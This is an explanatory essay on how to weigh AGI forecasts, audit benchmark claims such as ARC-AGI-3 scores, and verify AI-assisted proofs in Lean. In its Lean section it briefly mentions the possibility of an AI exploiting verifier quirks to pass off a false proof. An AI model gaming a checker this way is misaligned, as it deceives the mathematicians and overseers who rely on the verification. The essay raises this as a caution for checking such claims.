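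The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. It was 69 years in the 2023 survey and also exceeded 60 years in those of 2016 and 2022. This gap is hard to defend logically, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to differences in the surrounding questions. Before forecasting full automation, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may have given later dates because they had just pictured the hardest case. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

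The researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for full automation. This lends some support to the earlier date, though it assumes that researchers can judge how far away human level is.

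A survey's final date depends partly on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, and an analyst fits a curve through them, then combines hundreds of these curves into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. When Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers with a different method, the date changed from 2061 to 2058.

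When researchers disagree widely, a few of them can move the combined date much further than the change in anyone's evidence would justify. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers are sure that AGI will arrive in 2035, and the other 49 are sure it will arrive in 2100. The average probability passes 50 percent in 2035. If two of the 51 switch to 2100, it doesn't pass 50 percent until 2100. Real answers are more spread out than this, but a few people can still have a large effect. So although the combined date for full automation dropped by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, that does not mean a typical researcher changed their forecast by 48 years.

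### Who answers, and whether the answers fit together

A 2018 survey at three AI conferences showed how much forecasts depend on who is asked. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports 164 complete responses, 45 of them from a conference on human-level AI. Respondents there gave earlier dates, and were more certain of them, than respondents at the two general conferences. The same kind of selection gives AI companies a disproportionate share of people who believe in AGI.

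AI Impacts found smaller differences of this kind in its own sample. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so a perfectly representative survey would probably give a slightly earlier date. Women were also less likely to respond, but there are too few women in the field for this to change the result much.

Researchers' dates for HLMI don't seem to come from their forecasts of particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years moved later, even though the date for HLMI moved earlier. A researcher who now thinks machines will take longer to do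 most of the listed tasks needs some further reason to expect them to do every task sooner.

Researchers may have had a good reason to bring their forecasts forward by 13 years. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and a single system that could talk about almost anything may have convinced them that generality was easier than they had thought. They may also have been swayed by the mood of the year. The survey can't separate these explanations, so the drop is stronger evidence that researchers were excited than that they had good evidence for the new date.

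In an October 2026 survey, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five years. But 52 percent thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery. This presents a similar puzzle, because at least 17 percent of the researchers must think both that AGI is here or at most five years off and that it needs such a discovery. They may expect the discovery soon. Because the survey was small and defined AGI much more loosely than HLMI, it is best read as a sign of how readily some researchers now say that AGI has arrived.

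### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and update their forecasts as news comes in. It scores the forecasts for accuracy and combines them. One of its best-known questions is when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known.

In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters' combined estimate for the arrival of human-like AI was around 2050. By 2023 it was January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The estimate then moved later, even though AI systems were improving quickly. It was December 2026 when 1,554 people had forecast, and September 2027 when about 1,800 had.

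The forecast moved later partly because time passed. The earlier forecast had a 50 percent date of December 2026, with a 25 percent chance that the event would happen by September 2025 and a 75 percent chance that it would happen by October 2029. Suppose a forecaster held exactly those views and then learned only that September 2025 had passed without the event. She would have to drop the first 25 percent and scale up the rest. Her new 50 percent date would be the date by which she had previously given the event a 62.5 percent chance, around early 2028. The actual move to September 2027 was smaller than that, so it doesn't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

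The question's conditions explain some of the rest. A single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, answer Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice. A company gains little by showing that one system can do all of this, so the question could stay open long after AI has reached the level of ability it was meant to detect. Forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will bother to run the test.

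A similar detail led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport a forecast. Its panel had estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the best match for 2030, and the institute reported these shares as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ greatly. Suppose everyone on the panel is 60 percent sure that progress will be slow. If they can see clearly in 2030 what happened, almost all of them will choose the same scenario, so the share choosing slow progress will be close to either 0 or 100 percent. A reader pointed out the mistake and the institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

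### Forecasts that came out wrong in each direction

None of the dates that surveys have given for AGI has arrived yet. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys, the earliest published in 1972, and every combined date was later than 2030. Researchers don't always expect too much, as the 1972 survey shows. Donald Michie, an AI pioneer in Britain, asked people at a lecture series in London when they expected machines of roughly human intelligence, and the majority said in fifty years or more. No such machine existed by 2022, so the majority was right. The deadlines in Simon's more famous forecast and the one attributed to Minsky had passed decades earlier.

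In the best-known attempt to judge individual predictions, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't move an estimate.

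Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions could not be told apart from other people's. AI Impacts later found that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, not whether they were an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts regrouped the data, people who worked on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The similarity between old and new predictions doesn't depend on that column. But all 95 predictions were public statements, and people with a striking date to offer are more likely to make their predictions public, so the collection is a poor guide to what the average researcher believed.

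Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate short-term progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems did so in July 2025. The institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts in the subject 8.6 percent.

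The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and a perfect score is 0. The experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters about 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Both groups did badly, but the experts gave nearly four times as much probability to what happened, so by Bayes' rule the evidence from this question favours them by almost 4 to 1. It would be rash to rank the groups by this one question out of 172.

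Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), which covers a later set of questions, also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But high benchmark scores are easier to achieve than AGI, so a forecaster could be too cautious about every benchmark and still be right about AGI.

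Forecasters who expect very fast progress have erred in the other direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. When the group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the things it could measure had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take three.

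Some news stories treated the changes in the group's forecasts as more significant than the group did. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings, and described gradual changes in their own 50 percent dates. They had graded their own forecasts, which is a weakness, but most people who publish dates for AGI have never graded theirs.

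No single correction fits all these results. Adding ten years to every forecast would have made the Olympiad forecasts worse, and subtracting ten would have made Simon's worse. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five types of forecaster, concludes that none seems especially reliable, but still places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion. That is a fair reading, since the forecast dates run from the present to the next century.

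### Using expectations

Suppose an observer who starts at 10 percent hears from twelve excited people in one week: six employees of one laboratory, four investors and two professors. Before she changes her estimate, she should find out what each person has seen. If the employees and investors are describing the same unreleased model and the professors are describing a separate published result, she has two independent pieces of evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for each, her estimate rises to 26 percent. If the professors were also reacting to the unreleased model, she has only one piece of evidence, and her estimate rises to 17 percent. When she can't find out, the lower figure is safer, because treating all twelve reports as independent would raise her estimate to more than 99 percent.

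Some of the twelve may deserve more weight because someone has graded their earlier forecasts. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, but people can have one on related questions that resolve within a year or two, such as next year's test scores or the length of task that a system can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, expects systems to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, a forecast that anyone will be able to check within four years. A good record over one year is only modest evidence of skill over ten, but it is better evidence than seniority or one famous success.

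Survey dates are most useful when compared with earlier answers to the same question. The change in the HLMI date from 2047 to 2042 is more informative than 2042 itself. The wording and the method of combining answers can each shift a single date by many years, but both stayed almost the same between the two surveys. Small changes are still unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, and with so few people even that 14-year shift could have been chance.

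The observer also needs to ask what caused a change, because her estimate may already account for that cause. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT. If she tried ChatGPT in 2022 and shortened her estimate then, she had little reason to shorten it again when thousands of researchers reported doing the same.

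## Checking a benchmark result

Even after discounting researchers' excitement, an observer still has to judge the results that caused it. Many of these results are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, leaving almost no room for a higher score. In March, no leading model had scored even 1 percent on it.

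The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built ARC-AGI-3 out of 135 small video games, which it describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player can only understand them by trying things and watching what happens.

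ARC Prize tested Astra under two sets of conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent under one and 99.9 percent under the other. Both scores are sound, but ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The checks that explain why also apply to other benchmark scores.

### Who ran the test

A company that tests its own model can choose the settings, pick the run it reports and leave out tests that went badly. ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself. It accepts donations from AI companies, but under its testing policy it names its donors, gives them no special access to the private games and has three outside academics review its methods.

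OpenAI calculated many of the other scores in its announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that several numbers had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back to 4.2. The score of Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version and setup, and some of its changes favoured Anthropic.

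The mathematics scores also come from a very small test. All the percentages that Forlini lists for it match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so Fable's ten-point drop equals four problems. On a test that size, chance alone can easily move a score of 83 percent by six points in either direction.

In an earlier case involving the same test, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. In January 2025 Epoch confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and answers, under an oral agreement not to train on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But when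 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using more computing power or a different selection of problems.

A score can also come from a model that nobody outside the company can use. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. LMArena now marks a score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release.

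In both the o3 and Llama cases, the problem showed up when someone outside the company tested the released model and got a lower score.

### Whether the questions were private

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath mattered because of the risk of contamination, which occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or answers. A contaminated model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. The usual sign is a high score on public questions and a much lower one on hidden questions of the same kind, as when GPT-4 solved ten old coding problems and no recent ones. There was a similar gap on the first ARC test, which used static puzzles instead of games. The program that won its 2020 competition solved 39 percent of the public puzzles and only 17 percent of a hidden set, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

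Test questions are hard to keep secret when the model is commercial, because the tester has to send them to the company's computers. ARC Prize makes the companies agree not to store the questions. It tests these models on 55 games that it calls "semi-private" and keeps another 55 under much tighter control. Astra's two scores are for the semi-private games.

Hidden questions offer less protection if a developer can produce thousands like them. In the first two ARC tests, the player saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as bare numbers, the model wrote in its reasoning that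 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt had not mentioned it.

ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets, since a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private games have leaked. But ARC Prize describes the private games as much harder in its paper and the public ones as harder in its testing policy. Until it resolves this contradiction, outsiders can't tell what gap to expect.

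### Which harness the model used

A harness is the software that gives a model its task, keeps its notes and runs its tools during a test. Astra's two scores differ because of the harness.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote and loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when it grows too long.

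OpenAI had argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on the same two features. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT uses both, so the official harness had tested Sol without features that ChatGPT users have.

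This is a fair complaint, but some harnesses do contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a version of one game with the harness and zero without it. On another game, the model scored zero both ways. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses built for the test and accepts general settings that every customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he conceded "a potential parity issue", since different companies' models would run under different settings. Astra's 99.9 percent meets his standard because OpenAI offers the features to any developer and they worked on hidden games.

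Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same conditions as the other models, so this score shows how it compares with Sol, which scored 7.8 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 30.2 percent. The 99.9 percent score shows what Astra can do with the memory that OpenAI built for it. That setup is closer to what a customer gets.

Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, which mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch story made this comparison. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points are the gap between the two models in the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so Astra may not be the only model that can do this with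 enough help.

### Cost and number of attempts

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
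| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Both headline figures are the best of six runs. This hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, since even the worst run scored 96.7 percent, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. If repeated runs of one model vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of six will beat the average run by nearly 4 points on average, although the model is no better. OpenAI states in its announcement that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. Before publication, it sent journalists a draft that listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, while the live page lists 99.99 percent.

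ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which could be chance or a real effect. It is clearer that memory helped more than longer reasoning, because Astra with memory and no reasoning effort easily beat Astra with maximum effort and only a notepad.

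Costs show whether a result is practical. Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it, so Astra cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who finished the game. Prices for the same ability tend to fall, but in September 2026 it was still cheaper to hire people. All twelve runs also cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

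### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. So the claim is true of people as a group, but a typical person can't solve every game.

The scores depend on a stricter baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who finished it by how many actions they took and uses the middle player's total. When the number of players is even, it uses the slower of the middle two. A model's score for the level is

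(baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed 100 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Suppose four of ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, and the baseline is 40 actions. With scores capped at 100 percent, the first three people get 100 percent, the fourth gets (40/50)², or 64 percent, and the six who failed get 0. The average score is 36 percent on a level that "humans can solve". OpenAI estimated from the published records of real games that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public set.

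The forum post *momom2's Shortform* accused ARC Prize of choosing its measures so that people would score high and machines low. People's 100 percent score does follow from how ARC Prize selected the games, but the scoring rule can't explain why models did so badly in March. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level that a model finishes earns at least (1/5)², or 4 percent. The best model scored half a percent in total, so it finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

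The strict baseline also makes Astra's success more impressive. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore did better than the median successful player, and far better than the average tester.

The 62.7 percent is harder to interpret because a model could get that score either by finishing every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline or by matching the baseline on most games and failing the rest. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The second explanation is therefore more likely, and Astra with only a notepad probably failed to understand many games.

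On the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, it was easy to miss when machines caught up with the average participant. ARC Prize had again described every puzzle as solvable by humans, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculated from the published data that the average participant solved 53 percent or fewer. GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9 percent, at $1.90 a puzzle, which would have looked like only about half the human level to a reader who took that level to be 100 percent.

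### Whether the answer key is right

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of good models and can raise those of models that have memorised the key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects and grades solutions with hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code for all 500 problems but failed the faulty tests would score about 84 percent. A score well above that would be a reason to suspect memorisation, and the audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

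Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Two of those are public samples, which probably explains the scores out of 41. Scores from before and after the correction are only roughly comparable.

Outsiders can sometimes spot errors in a benchmark's answer key before anyone audits it. If several strong models from different companies give the same "wrong" answer to a question, someone should check the question.

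### Whether the gain carries over to a fresh test

A developer who knows a test's format can train for it without seeing any of the questions. The best check is a test that developers have had no chance to prepare for.

The researcher Guanghan Ning ran such a check on Opus 5 in July 2026, after the model scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format of the benchmark's games became public. Ning tested it on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus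 5 having been trained on games of the same kind.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that the new model had improved across Witness as a whole. Most likely, part of the gain was general and part was specific to the kind of test. Estimating how much was general would take results from many more unfamiliar games.

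For Astra, the evidence on this point is mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. On the version in use at the launch, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, though a model that was better at everything should have scored higher. Within days the firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and on its table of 7 September Astra shared first place with Fable 5.1. The older version may have been too easy to show the difference between Astra and Sol.

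### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, and learn it just as efficiently. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system can do this. Each game in the test has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and a move always has the same effect in the same situation. Jobs and scientific problems are rarely like that. In the Information Age article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the test measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

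The test is better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it. A system that can't learn games that ordinary people pick up in ten minutes is not AGI under ARC Prize's definition, so the low scores of March 2026 were strong evidence that no model then available was AGI. Astra scored well enough that this evidence doesn't apply to it. Its result is still an advance, and ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, calls it a step change.

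### What fast saturation shows

Benchmarks used to last longer. ARC Prize's first test was useful from 2019 to 2024. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and the latest ones have saturated even faster.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5%, March 2025 | 52.9%, December 2025; 90.4%, July 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 (corrected set) |
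| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 30.2%, July 2026; 62.7%, September 2026 |

Steady progress can look like a sudden leap on tests like these. Suppose that all the problems on a test are about equally hard, and that a model's odds of solving one triple every three months. If the score starts at 0.6 percent, it will be 1.7 percent after one quarter and then 5, 14, 32, 59, 81 and 93 percent. The models score 5 percent or less for the first six months and solve nearly the whole test fifteen months later, though their odds grow at the same rate throughout. So a quick climb from 5 percent to 95 shows that models have passed through a certain range of difficulty, but not that overall progress has accelerated.

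If the score passes the other checks, saturation shows that models have gained an ability they recently lacked. It can also show that forecasters were too cautious, as happened with the Mathematical Olympiad. A saturated benchmark is of little further use, because a model that barely reached the ceiling gets about the same score as one that could have gone much further.

A model can score near the top of one test and do poorly on another. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and, even with tools, 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. New benchmarks are built around tasks that current models fail, so there will always be some low scores. Astra's low scores show that it has gaps, but not how long they will last.

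### Easy feats come first

Yudkowsky, who argued that no clear warning of AGI will come, gives another reason to be cautious about impressive results. He calls it adverse selection. People can't tell in advance exactly how hard a task is for a machine. Suppose a hundred tasks look equally hard, but ten have a shortcut that needs no general intelligence. Machines will probably do those ten first. Observers who took success at any of the hundred as a sign of general intelligence will then see ten signs in a row, although machines are no closer to doing the other ninety.

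For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining about 200 million positions a second and rating them with rules that its engineers and chess experts had tuned by hand. Many people had thought that a machine would need something like human understanding to win, but Deep Blue used a shortcut that was of little use outside chess.

That approach failed at Go, which has far more possible moves and no simple way to rate a position. AlphaGo judged positions using neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. DeepMind soon removed the human games, and by the end of 2017 the same program design could learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by self-play alone. AlphaGo's victory was therefore better evidence of progress towards general methods. But it still depended on the computer being able to play millions of practice games against itself and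 always determine who won, and most work doesn't allow this.

This contrast is a reason to ask how a machine achieved a feat and what else the same method can do. Astra does fairly well on these questions because OpenAI did not build it to play games, though it may have trained on some games.

Adverse selection also has trouble explaining gains on many unrelated tests at once. If each success came from its own shortcut, a model that did well on one test would often do badly on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index checks for something close to this. Epoch gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, then finds the values that best fit all the known scores with the formula

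expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

The formula gives each model one capability number and predicts a score of 50 percent when that number equals the benchmark's difficulty. It would fit poorly if many models were good at mathematics and bad at everything else, but it predicts scores on dozens of benchmarks fairly well. On this scale, GPT-4 was at about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Astra at 167 in September 2026. A separate lucky shortcut for every test could not plausibly explain that rise.

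But although the benchmarks cover different subjects, nearly all of them take place on a computer and have answers that a program can check. ARC Prize argues that today's models improve most reliably under those conditions, because developers can train them on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Selection can therefore skew the choice of whole benchmarks as well as single feats. The index is good evidence of broad progress on tasks that are easy to score, which don't include learning a job over several months.

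## Checking a claimed discovery

Because a new discovery has no answer key, an observer has to ask whether the claim is the one people care about, whether it is correct and new, what people contributed, how many attempts failed, and whether the method works on anything else.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to tokenfeed's *an ai disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years*, GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Others confirmed the proof the next day.

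### The right statement

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. It is zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that this estimate is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes below a large number *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π), which is about 1.1 million for a trillion. This limit would hold even for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

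Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal verification language that lets a computer check a proof step by step, instead of a proof that people could read. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but it cannot confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out.

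A Lean statement can be flawed without producing an error message. If a theorem assumes a number that is both less than 2 and greater than 3, Lean will accept any conclusion, because no such number exists. Lean's standard library also sets 1/0 equal to 0, so a carelessly written formula may be true only because of that convention. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that an AI could exploit such quirks to make a false proof look believable. Earlier that year, an amateur had posted Lean files about the Riemann hypothesis, and they compiled. The amateur later conceded in the community's chat archive that the first version was more of a sketch, and posted a rebuilt version that they claimed proved the full hypothesis.

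Alpöge's statement was easier to check because other people had written it before he had a proof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) how they added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics in Lean. In words, it says that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib supplies an arbitrary value and the statement leaves that point out.)

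A comparison tool starts from a short trusted file containing only the statement and checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, using the same definitions. Two such tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes this and his other tests.

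The wording matters just as much for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can break down, with the speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had found such a breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The prize problem allows such a force, so the result answers the institute's question, but it doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without one.

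In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on *n* switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on", and the solver must say whether some setting satisfies them all. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. A method from 1999 needs only about (4/3)ⁿ, which for 100 switches is about 3 trillion steps instead of 10³⁰. The hypothesis is that such improvements have a limit: there is some number *b* greater than 1 for which every method needs at least *b*ⁿ steps on the hardest large puzzles. Disproving it requires a method that takes fewer than *b*ⁿ steps on large puzzles for every *b* above 1, however close to 1.

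An AFP interview in The Standard (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. This description is too strong, since the method from 1999 already does far better, and it makes the disproof sound more practical than it is. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the formal proof, written in Lean, establishes a slightly slower method than OpenAI's paper does, but one still fast enough to disprove the hypothesis.

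### How Lean checks a proof

Lean stores a proof as a long expression built from smaller ones. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts each piece only if it follows from earlier pieces by one of a few fixed rules. If a step needs a certain number to be odd, the kernel rejects the file unless it contains a proof that the number is odd. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the step, and however many wrong ideas came before it.

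The two obvious ways to cheat are to write "sorry", a Lean command that skips a step, and to add an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof. Rute thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and Alpöge's five main theorems use only the three standard ones. Roughly, these let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and treat a group of equivalent objects as one object.

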